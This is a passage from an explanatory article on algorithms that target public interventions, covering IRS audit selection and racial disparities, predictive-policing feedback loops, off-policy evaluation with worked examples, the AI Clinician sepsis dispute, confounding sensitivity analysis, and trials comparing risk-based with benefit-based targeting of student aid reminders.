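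How much this harms the ranking depends on how the effect varies. Boning and colleagues found it relatively consistent across the income distribution. If it were also a constant multiple of each person's adjustment, ranking by the immediate adjustment would still put returns in the right order. But an algorithm chooses among individuals with similar incomes, and an average for an income group does not show which of them will change their behaviour. Henderson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that no-change audits can reduce later compliance, in which case the reward for such an audit should be negative rather than zero.

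The effect on people the IRS did not audit is harder to measure. Henderson and colleagues leave deterrence out of their model because the evidence is mixed and it is unclear how much taxpayers know about their chances of an audit. They do point out that some randomness is useful, because if selection is predictable, people in the groups it ignores can stop complying. The minimum probability in ABS gives everybody some chance of an audit.

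### Which underpayments the algorithm looks for

The choice of reward also affects who is audited. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the disparity. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of 0.54%.

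Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Black claimants are 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants, and the disparity persists among people who underpaid by similar amounts.

To find out why, the researchers simulated different selection algorithms on nearly 72,000 random audits, which avoided the selective labels in ordinary audit records. An algorithm that targeted overclaimed credits, as the main IRS programme for these claimants does, chose Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while one that targeted total unpaid tax chose them at a lower rate.

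The largest underpayments among claimants come from people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. The largest underpayers in this group are disproportionately not Black. Much of what they owe is tax on the hidden income, which an algorithm misses if it counts only overclaimed credits. Returns from Black claimants more often appear to break the rules on claiming children, which produces larger adjustments to the credit itself.

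Switching the objective to total unpaid tax would find more underpayment among the same number of audited claimants. Each audit would also cost more, because examiners would spend more time on business income and less on whether a child qualifies. About 70% of audits take place by mail, which is much cheaper than in person. An agency with a tight budget therefore has a reason to keep the narrower objective, even though it recovers less.

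The objective explains only part of the disparity, which is larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some features, such as indirect signs of who has custody of a child, predict less well for some groups than for others. They could not publish the details of the IRS's confidential algorithm, so this part of their evidence is only suggestive. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that the IRS regularly reviews its automated system for choosing returns that claim refundable credits, but does not check it for unintended bias.

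### What the IRS has done since

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating their results into its audit selection but would not use any of the paper's models directly. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviews three of the agency's AI projects for choosing returns, or items on them, to examine. According to the report, these models learn from current returns, for example by looking for entries that do not fit together in the usual way. Unlike a bandit, which would adjust to what its audits found, they do not rely on past audit results. They flag unusual returns, but an unusual return is only an indicator of unpaid tax.

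TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether its models improved on earlier methods. One model had been flagging corporate returns since March 2021, but the division using it had no specific data on the outcomes of the resulting audits. The IRS had tested its models before launch, using random samples with controls and old audit results, but it lacked an adequate process for tracking them afterwards. It agreed to set one up, subject to staffing.

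The IRS had also piloted a model for selecting individual returns. The pilot suggested that the model would bring in more tax per hour of examiners' time but also produce more no-change audits, and the agency had not decided whether to use it. In the replay, better predictions had reduced no-change audits compared with random selection, but an agency that already uses a risk score needs to compare a new model with that score.

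The IRS is also changing how it selects returns for its research audits. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that in 2019 the agency chose 4,000 returns with a new AI method and 4,000 in the traditional way. The following year it used AI to choose the whole sample of about 1,500. Weighting can account for this change only if the IRS records each return's chance of selection. In 2024, GAO recommended that the IRS develop a plan to evaluate the redesigned process.

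The agency's use of AI has grown since then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from reporting. Money, citing Tax Notes, mentions a $1.8 million contract with the software company Palantir to test three models for selecting cases. Because about half of the AI uses are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether a bandit algorithm is choosing any live audits.

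Total audit revenue alone would not show whether the models work, because any effect of a new model would be mixed up with the effect of staff cuts. Revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

In October 2026, Jory Heckman reported that the head of the IRS wanted AI to make up for some of the agency's limited staff, after it had cut more than a quarter of its workforce the year before (*Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026). A month later, an IRS official said the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases (Contestability, *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"*, 2026). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found inconsistencies in how the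 IRS tracks data-quality checks for its high-impact models (Bracken, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). The IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026).

### Simulated patrols in Oakland

Policing has no equivalent of the research audit. Police record the crimes that residents report and those that officers come across, but no local data set covers all the other crimes. Researchers who want to test a patrol policy without sending officers out therefore have to simulate the crimes as well as the patrols.

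Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared estimated drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

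The researchers then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each area has a background rate, and each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast there. For every day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the areas with the highest forecasts. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

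In this first result, the algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time. They fed the extra crimes back into the data, and the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

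Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it does not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not examine any of the company's actual predictions. According to Motherboard, the Oakland police had turned the technology down. The study is therefore evidence about an algorithm and a kind of data, not about what happened in Oakland.

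*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), a reply from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that the feedback result does not depend on accurate estimates of drug use. If patrols lead to more recorded crime, even initially representative records will become unrepresentative. This is a good answer to doubts about the health survey, but the result still depends on the extra 20%, which the researchers assumed, and on patrols preventing no crime.

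### Balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out when such a feedback loop runs away. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for the crimes recorded in A and black balls for those in B. The colour of the ball drawn each day determines which area the officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour.

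When the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not settle at an equal split, because its long-run composition depends on the starting balls and on chance. The two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn started with those numbers and the crime rates were equal, the first area would keep receiving about 62% of patrols, when the right share was half.

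When the crime rates differ, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the area with more crime, however small the difference. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols end up in B. But this result holds in the limit, which the urn can take extremely long to approach. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, its average path puts only about 70% of patrols in B after 1.4 million recorded crimes. For a gap this small, the practical danger is that old records determine the allocation for years. With larger gaps, patrols can concentrate in one area much sooner. In the researchers' simulations, which used estimated drug-use rates for the two busiest parts of Oakland, the first area had all the patrols by the end of 1,000 days, although its right share was 56.7%.

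Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. Let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates, and let w be the weight of crimes that officers discover, with 1 − w for crimes that residents report. The long-run share x of patrols in A then satisfies

x = [(1 − w)λ_A + wλ_A x] / [(1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B) + w(λ_A x + λ_B(1 − x))].

If the two kinds of crime have equal weight, the Oakland rates give x ≈ 60%, while the correct figure is 56.7%. The records still bias x upward, but there is no runaway. The mix of data therefore matters a great deal. A forecast of drug crime based on arrests is much more exposed to these problems than a forecast of burglaries based on victims' reports, as long as victims in different areas are equally likely to report them.

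Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. Before a discovered crime enters the data, the system discards it with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to that area. If two areas have equal crime but A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, officers will discover nine times as many crimes in A. The system then discards 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B, so the two areas contribute equally. Weighting audits works on the same principle, giving less weight to results from cases the policy was likely to select.

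The correction only filters the incoming data, so it needs no access to the forecasting software. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the right share. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around that share.

The correction depends on assumptions that a police force may not meet. In the simulations, the officer's daily destination was chosen by chance, so both areas kept some probability of a visit. A force that always patrols the areas with the highest forecasts never visits the others, and filtering cannot supply crimes that nobody was there to discover. The model also assumes that officers and residents record crime at rates that match the true ones. The researchers acknowledge that if reporting is skewed, the feedback loop remains and their correction may fail.

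In the urn model, crime rates never respond to an officer's presence, which is its most important limitation for decisions about patrols. The model can show whether the records still reflect where crime occurs, but not whether patrols prevent it. Measuring prevention requires field data, such as results from the randomised trials that PredPol's developers ran.

### Reinforcement learning for patrols

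Researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning to plan patrols, because sending a car to one place now affects which calls it can reach later. It is unclear whether any police force has deployed such a system. PredPol's published algorithm forecasts crime from past records but does not learn which patrols work, so it is not an example.

A reinforcement learner would need many trials, so developers would probably train it in a simulator first. The simulator would have to include an assumption about how crime responds to patrols, and the learned policy could be no better than that assumption.

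The urn model also shows why the choice of reward would matter. If each area should receive patrols in proportion to its crime, as Ensign and colleagues assume, sending every patrol to the area with 11% crime is a failure. But that allocation is optimal for a bandit algorithm rewarded for the number of crimes its officers discover. Correcting the data would not change this, because even with perfectly accurate crime rates the algorithm would get the most reward by keeping every patrol in that area. Rewarding it for a fall in recorded crime creates the opposite problem, because it could increase its reward by sending officers where they find little to record.

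## Estimating a new policy's effect from past decisions

Researchers could replay old tax audits because an audit does not change a return already filed. Coaching, calls and medical treatment can change the outcome, so an old file records only what happened after the action someone chose at the time. Off-policy evaluation methods use such files to estimate how well a new policy would perform. They appeal to agencies because they rely on decisions already made and don't require experimenting on anyone.

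A hypothetical employment office has files on 1,000 jobseekers. It had 500 coaching places, and caseworkers gave most of them to people who had recently lost their jobs.

| Group | Decision | People | Found work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently unemployed | Coached | 400 | 248 (62%) |
| Recently unemployed | Not coached | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Long-term unemployed | Coached | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Long-term unemployed | Not coached | 400 | 100 (25%) |

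In total, 448 people, or 44.8%, found work. The office is considering a learned policy that would give all 500 places to the long-term unemployed.

### Reweighting, modelling and combining the two

The simplest method keeps the cases where the caseworker did what the new policy would have done, and weights them up to represent everyone. This is inverse-probability weighting, as in the audit lottery. Let b(a|x) be the probability that the old policy took action a for a person with recorded features x, and π(a|x) the probability under the new policy. Y is the outcome, here 1 if the person found work. Over n past cases, the estimate is

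V = (1/n) × Σ [π(Aᵢ|Xᵢ) / b(Aᵢ|Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ.

The new policy matches the past decision in 200 cases, those of the 100 recently unemployed people who received no coaching and the 100 long-term unemployed people who did. Each of these decisions had a probability of 0.2, so each case gets a weight of 5, while the other 800 get a weight of zero. The estimate is (5 × 60 + 5 × 40) / 1,000 = 50%, a gain of 52 jobs.

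The office could instead fit an outcome model, m(x, a), to predict the result of action a for a person with features x. It would then average the model's predictions under the new policy. This method can use all 1,000 files, so its estimate usually varies less from sample to sample. But any error in the model carries over to the estimate. If the model predicts that 50% of coached long-term unemployed people find work, when the true figure is 40%, the estimate rises to 55%.

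Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's predictions and uses the reweighted cases to correct them:

V = (1/n) × Σ { m(Xᵢ, π) + [π(Aᵢ|Xᵢ) / b(Aᵢ|Xᵢ)] × [Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)] }.

Here m(Xᵢ, π) is the prediction for person i under the action the new policy would assign. The faulty model predicted that 50 of the 100 coached long-term unemployed people would find work, but only 40 did. Multiplying this shortfall of 10 by five gives 50 jobs, or 5 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 50%.

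An accurate model also protects against wrong weights. Suppose the office wrongly believes the 200 matching decisions had a probability of 0.25 and gives them a weight of 4. Reweighting alone would give an estimate of 40%, but the doubly robust estimate stays at 50% because the weight multiplies the model's average error, which is zero. If both the model and the weights are wrong, the estimate is 51%.

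*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied this technique, which statisticians had developed for incomplete data, to contextual bandits. The estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the outcome model is accurate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) also covers policies that change over time, as the policy of a bandit algorithm does.

### What the records have to contain

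Like any comparison within records, these methods require overlap and no unrecorded factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If caseworkers had never coached a long-term unemployed person, there would be no overlap for that group, and reweighting would have no cases to use. An outcome model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from the recently unemployed, but its output would not show that the estimate was a guess.

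The analyst also needs the probability of each past decision. Software that chooses by lottery can store it, but caseworkers record only what they decided, so the analyst has to estimate the probability from the features in the file.

Caseworkers often have unrecorded reasons for their choices. In the example, 40% of coached long-term unemployed people found work, compared with 25% of the others. Caseworkers may have chosen at random, in which case coaching added 15 percentage points. Or they may have noticed who was most motivated and coached those people, 40% of whom would have found work anyway, in which case coaching added nothing. The files would be the same in either case. To tell which explanation is right, the office would need to know how many of the coached people would have found work without coaching, but it has no record of that, and collecting more files of the same kind would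 not provide one.

Liu and colleagues describe agencies' current decisions as a mixture of institutional policy, priority categories and human discretion. Each of these can complicate off-policy evaluation. A strict rule is easy to record but leaves no overlap, because everyone in a category gets the same decision. Discretion creates overlap, but often for reasons missing from the file, such as a social worker's memory of a client's history and goals. A lottery with recorded odds avoids both problems.

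### Ten decisions in a row

For a series of decisions, the weight of one person's history is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = Π [π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)],

where sₜ is the person's recorded situation at time t. If the new policy always prescribes one particular action, a single disagreement reduces the weight to zero.

Suppose an agency makes ten monthly decisions about each person, and each has a one-half chance of matching the new policy. All ten match with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 98 out of 100,000 histories can be used. A success rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even with no hidden confounding. If the two policies agreed on 90% of decisions, nearly 35,000 histories would remain.

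### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-documented dispute over such estimates concerns the AI Clinician, a 2018 reinforcement learning system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses and timing are uncertain. The developers used records of 17,083 intensive care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour period, the system assigned the patient to one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 dose combinations. Its main reward was for the patient surviving 90 days.

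The developers estimated the learned policy's value with a form of reweighting that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate less variable but can bias it. The policy's estimated value was well above that of the doctors' decisions, and patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest mortality. The university announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

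Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five developers, had already shown how both kinds of evidence can mislead in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They trained a similar system on the same database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the learned policy's recommended treatment at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors and the policy to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

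The ranking of policies also depended on the method. The learned policy seemed to beat the doctors under a doubly robust estimator. That apparent advantage disappeared under a method without an outcome model, and never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed best. The patients who matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, who were at lower risk to begin with.

The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that the records barely covered. How the researchers summarised a patient's history also mattered. When they repeated a simpler version with different random starting points for grouping patients, the policies recommended the same treatment only 26% of the time.

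The second kind of evidence, low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, was no stronger. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when the recommendations were random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose mainly meant that the patient was very sick.

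Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models its developers had built, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring method left the hard cases out of the system's score. If the system recommended a different treatment from the one the doctors gave and the patient died, the death lowered the doctors' score but barely affected the system's.

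Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied on behalf of the developers in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that their policy had benefited in the same way. It recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so it was not effectively a no-treatment policy. They also noted that cases where the doctor and the system disagreed are excluded from the estimate, whichever was right. Neither point shows that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were typical, which would require comparing how sick they were with how sick the other patients were.

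The developers also said they had restricted the system to treatments doctors used relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched its recommendation. That may be enough to evaluate one decision, but if each decision had a 5% chance of matching, only one patient history in 8,000 would match three in a row. The developers also reported that simulated patients under the doctors' policy died at almost exactly the real rate, 22.47% against 22.5%. This tests the model of current care but is little evidence of what would happen under different care, the same gap that made the pneumonia model dangerous.

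Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the system using one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their chart showing a recommendation of no treatment during a patient's hours of low blood pressure therefore came from a different model. The developers themselves wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

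### What followed in sepsis research

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed the AI Clinician against four defined hazards. This can catch dangerous recommendations but does not show that the others save lives. The next step was a feasibility study in working intensive care units, with a target of 64 patients. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial. The registry entry of the same name was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as "unknown". No randomised trial of the system appears to have followed.

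In a 2026 essay, *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski and four co-authors list outcomes "shaped by prior decisions" among the data problems that AI for sepsis still faces.

Two trials have tested a cruder version of the AI Clinician's general advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressors. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviews them alongside nine observational studies. In a trial of 1,563 patients, 14.0% of those assigned to less fluid and earlier vasopressors died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the other patients, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second trial, of 1,000 patients, both groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital. Neither trial tailored treatment to the patient as the AI Clinician would,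 so they don't refute it, but they show that the average shift it recommended is not enough to improve survival.

The observational studies disagreed sharply, even among the six of nine that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias. One of the six linked early vasopressors to an 83% higher hazard of death, and another to a 58% lower one. The sickest patients usually get these drugs first, and statistical adjustment did not produce a consistent answer.

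A later reinforcement learning study, OVISS, derived a rule for when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, and reported lower mortality among patients whose treatment had followed the rule. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors reading such studies, calls for caution because the benefit exceeded what randomised trials of the drug would suggest. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals that compares starting the drug earlier with starting it later, but does not test the learned rule.

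### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

Analysts cannot measure hidden confounding from the files, but they can do a sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a strength for the confounding and calculate how far the estimate could move. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) describes the general approach of defining a set of possible confounding situations and finding the policy's value in the worst of them.

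One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how much an unrecorded fact u can change the odds of an action:

1/Γ ≤ [b(a|x,u) / (1 − b(a|x,u))] ÷ [b(a|x) / (1 − b(a|x))] ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, unrecorded facts played no part. If Γ = 2, they could at most double or halve the odds.

In the employment office, caseworkers coached 20% of the 500 long-term unemployed people. With Γ = 2, a person's chance of being coached could have been anywhere from 11% to 33%. Each coached person then represents between 3 and 9 people instead of exactly 5, although the weights must add up to 500. In the worst case, caseworkers favoured people who would do well, so the 40 who found work represent only 3 people each, or 120 people in total (24% of the group). The same reasoning allows up to 30% to find work without coaching, so coaching could have reduced employment by 6 percentage points.

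| Γ | Possible chance of coaching | Possible effect on employment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +15 |
| 1.25 | 17% to 24% | +7 to +24 |
| 1.6 | 14% to 29% | 0 to +35 |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | −6 to +42 |

These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

A range that includes zero means that the direction of the effect depends on how caseworkers chose people. It does not show that coaching is useless, and the −6 is not a forecast of harm. The office can ask caseworkers how they chose and check how much recorded features change the odds of coaching. If schooling alone changes those odds by a factor of 1.5, the office would struggle to argue that a caseworker's impression after an hour's interview could not change them by a factor of 1.6. In that case, it should treat the 15-point gain as a reason to run a trial, not as a result.

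The uncertainty multiplies over a series of decisions. If ten past decisions match the new policy, and each had an even chance of doing so, that history normally has a weight of 1,024. If hidden reasons can raise or lower the odds by a factor of up to 1.6 at every step, the weight could be anywhere from about 130 to 14,000. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same odds limit to series with no fixed end.

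The worst case can also guide the choice of policy. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. If there is enough data and the assumed Γ is large enough, the chosen policy should do no worse than the baseline. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues combine this worst-case approach with doubly robust estimation. With either method, an agency has to choose Γ by other means.

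Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, applied these checks to patient records. They used doubly robust estimation to study the effect of adding epinephrine to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. To secure overlap, they dropped 620 of the 3,035 patients because their estimated chance of receiving some treatment was close to zero or one, so the results do not apply to those patients. Epinephrine seemed to reduce the death rate by 9.7 percentage points in one database but increase it by 0.7 points in another. The second estimate was too imprecise to confirm or contradict the first.

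Zhang and colleagues also looked at patients on low doses of norepinephrine. A hidden factor could explain away the estimated benefit in this group only if it raised both the chance of receiving epinephrine and the chance of death about 2.2-fold. But the confidence interval was consistent with no effect, so chance alone could account for the result.

Estimates of a learned policy's effect can also be too optimistic when they come from the data used to build it. Their policy's estimated mortality was 27.9% on that data but 37.9% on patients held back from the fitting. An agency should accept only estimates from held-back data.

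### Negative controls and past trials

A negative control can sometimes reveal hidden confounding that the outcome of interest cannot. It is an outcome that the action could not have affected, such as a jobseeker's earnings in the year before coaching. The office would run the same weighted comparison on those earnings, leaving them out of the features it adjusts for. If coached people earned more before coaching, coaching cannot be the reason, and the estimate for later employment is suspect too. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because caseworkers may have responded to something that past earnings don't reflect, such as a recent job offer.

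Zhang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for groups of patients in which they had not predicted an effect. Epinephrine could still have changed survival in those groups, so the comparison does not test for confounding in the same way.

A past trial provides a stronger check. If an agency once randomised the same action, analysts can estimate its effect from ordinary files and compare the estimate with the trial result. Kallus and Zhou did something similar with the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time. They learned treatment policies from the observational data and assessed them on the trial data. Policies that ignored hidden confounding caused harm, while the worst-case method could improve on the baseline across a range of possible treatment effects.

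If the estimate disagrees with the trial, the agency should not trust the same method and files for a new policy. If it agrees, the agency has grounds to trust the method for similar people and a similar action. Agreement on coaching would be weak evidence that the method works for benefit sanctions, because caseworkers base those decisions on different reasons.

### Which policies such estimates can reject or support

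Data on past decisions can be enough to reject a policy if its estimated benefit is too small even under favourable assumptions. With Γ = 2, coaching the long-term unemployed adds at most about 42 jobs per 100 places. If the programme needed to add 50 to justify its cost, the office could reject it without a trial, provided that sampling error could not account for the difference.

If few past histories match a policy, the records neither support nor contradict it, and the agency should treat it as untested, however high its estimated value. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to report how many cases count towards an estimate, and to stay with actions that people have already taken and policies close to current practice. They also suggest policies that offer several options with different probabilities, because more of the old cases then count. They think current methods are well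 suited to identifying small changes worth exploring further.

The evidence is strongest for a single decision with few options, many matching cases and a record of how likely each option was to be chosen. A small change to who gets a coaching call could meet these conditions, but a plan that changes ten successive decisions about each family almost certainly could not. If the estimate for the coaching change is favourable and remains so at a plausible Γ, it would justify a trial or a limited rollout with a holdout.

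If an agency made some of its past decisions by lottery and recorded the odds, hidden reasons could not have influenced those decisions, so the estimate comes close to a trial result for the options the lottery covered. Gazi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in practice as a cycle in which people analyse the data from one deployment before designing the next. An agency that records the odds of every choice during the first deployment can use them to evaluate candidate policies for the second.

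## Randomised trials that compare targeting by risk with targeting by benefit

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, with recorded probabilities, so analysts can use its data to compare many rules for choosing whom to help, including rules devised after the trial began. Several research teams have used trials this way to compare helping the people at highest risk with helping those who gain most.

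### Scoring many rules with one trial

Analysts score a rule on trial data with the same reweighting they apply to past decisions, except that the trial fixes each person's chance of receiving the action in advance. If that chance is one half, the random assignment matches any rule for about half the participants, so analysts can use the same data to score any number of rules. To score each rule on data not used to fit it, researchers often split the sample into ten parts, fit the rule on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat for each part.

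A targeting curve, also called a Qini curve or uplift curve, shows how the total benefit grows as an agency treats more people in the order a rule ranks them. The earlier coaching example, with three groups of 100 jobseekers, gives these extra jobs:

| Order of coaching | 100 places | 200 places | 300 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest benefit first (B, A, C) | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Highest risk first (A, B, C) | 2 | 17 | 18 |
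| Most likely to find work first (C, B, A) | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| Lottery | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The lottery produces a straight line, and a rule is worth using only where its curve lies above that line. With 100 places, targeting by risk does worse than the lottery, but with 200 it does better, because it ranks group B second. All the curves meet at 300 places because everyone gets a place.

The rank-weighted average treatment effect summarises such a curve in one number. For each share q of the population, the analyst subtracts the average effect in the whole population from the average effect among the top-ranked q. The summary is a weighted average of these differences, and a ranking no better than a lottery scores zero. In the coaching example, targeting by risk scores about −1.0 percentage points if every q has equal weight, but +0.1 if the weight is proportional to q. The proportional weighting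 gives the area between the Qini curve and the lottery line, while equal weights put more emphasis on the first people selected. An agency with a fixed budget should therefore check the curve at that budget rather than rely on the summary alone.

### Reminders to renew student aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two trials at community colleges of the City University of New York. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. The trials covered students who had not done so by February. The control group received their college's usual emails, while the others also received texts and emails that offered help and warned that students might pay more for college if they did not file.

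Among 25,167 students in 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the 30 June priority deadline from 37% to 43%, an average effect of 6.4 percentage points. Among 40,638 students in 2018, they raised it from 38% to 50%, an effect of 12.1 points.

The researchers then used the 2017 data, which had the larger control group, to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students. The figures below are derived from their results adjusted for students' characteristics, which show an average effect of 6.9 points.

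| Which 500 of 1,000 students get reminders | Extra students who file on time |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | 20 |
| Chosen by lottery | 34 |
| Largest effect according to a causal forest | 47 |
| Most likely to file without a reminder | 49 |
| Largest effect according to a simple model | 52 |
| All 1,000 students | 69 |

The simple model achieved about 75% of the full benefit with half the reminders. Targeting the students least likely to file achieved less than a third of the full benefit, much less than choosing students at random. The reminders seem to have worked best on students who were already close to filing. Some of the others had dropped out of college by the time the reminders went out, and reminders had less effect on students who had dropped out.

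Before the trial, an official could plausibly have argued for starting with either the least likely or the most likely filers. The official could have used past records to identify both groups, but not to tell which would respond. Athey and colleagues also cite an earlier study of customer retention, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

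The practical gain from targeting here is modest, because reminders are cheap and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so a college could remind every student. The measured outcome is also a proxy, since filing before a non-binding deadline does not show that a student received more aid or stayed in college.

### Why a simple model beat the causal forest

A causal forest estimates how an effect varies from person to person. The one in this study used 3,000 decision trees, each splitting students into small groups so that the effect of a reminder differed as much as possible between groups. To estimate the effect for one student, it compared reminded and unreminded students who often fell into the same groups as that student.

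This method can find patterns of almost any shape, but it needs a lot of data. The 2017 trial measured the average effect with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference in effect between two halves of the sample has twice that standard error, about 1.2 points, and comparisons between smaller groups have a larger one still. The forest found real differences but overestimated their size. Where it predicted a gap of 10 points between two groups, the actual gap was typically between 5.5 and 8 points. In one analysis, the quarter of students it ranked highest gained slightly less than the next quarter.

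The simple model began with an easier task, which was to predict each student's chance of filing without a reminder. It then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same factor:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α(x) + βT,

where P is the chance of filing, α(x) comes from the baseline prediction, T is 1 with a reminder and 0 without one, and β is the effect of the reminder. The trial therefore had to supply only one number about the effect instead of a separate estimate for every kind of student.

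The same percentage increase in odds has the largest effect on students whose chance of filing is near 50%. If a reminder raises the odds by 30%, a student with a 5% chance of filing moves to 6.4%, one with a 50% chance moves to 56.5%, and one with a 90% chance moves to 92.1%. The model therefore ranks students by how close their chance is to 50%. A college could have produced nearly the same ranking without a trial by assuming that the reminder raises every student's odds by the same percentage, but it would have had no evidence for that assumption.

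The confidence interval is 67% to 84% of the full benefit for the simple model and 60% to 77% for the forest. These intervals overlap, so the size of the simple model's advantage is uncertain. The advantage also depends on the setting. In simulations based on the same students, the simple model did well when effects varied little, but the forest did best when the researchers tripled the variation. Halving the sample favoured the simple model. A hybrid that used both the baseline predictions and the forest's estimates performed nearly as well as the better method in most cases.

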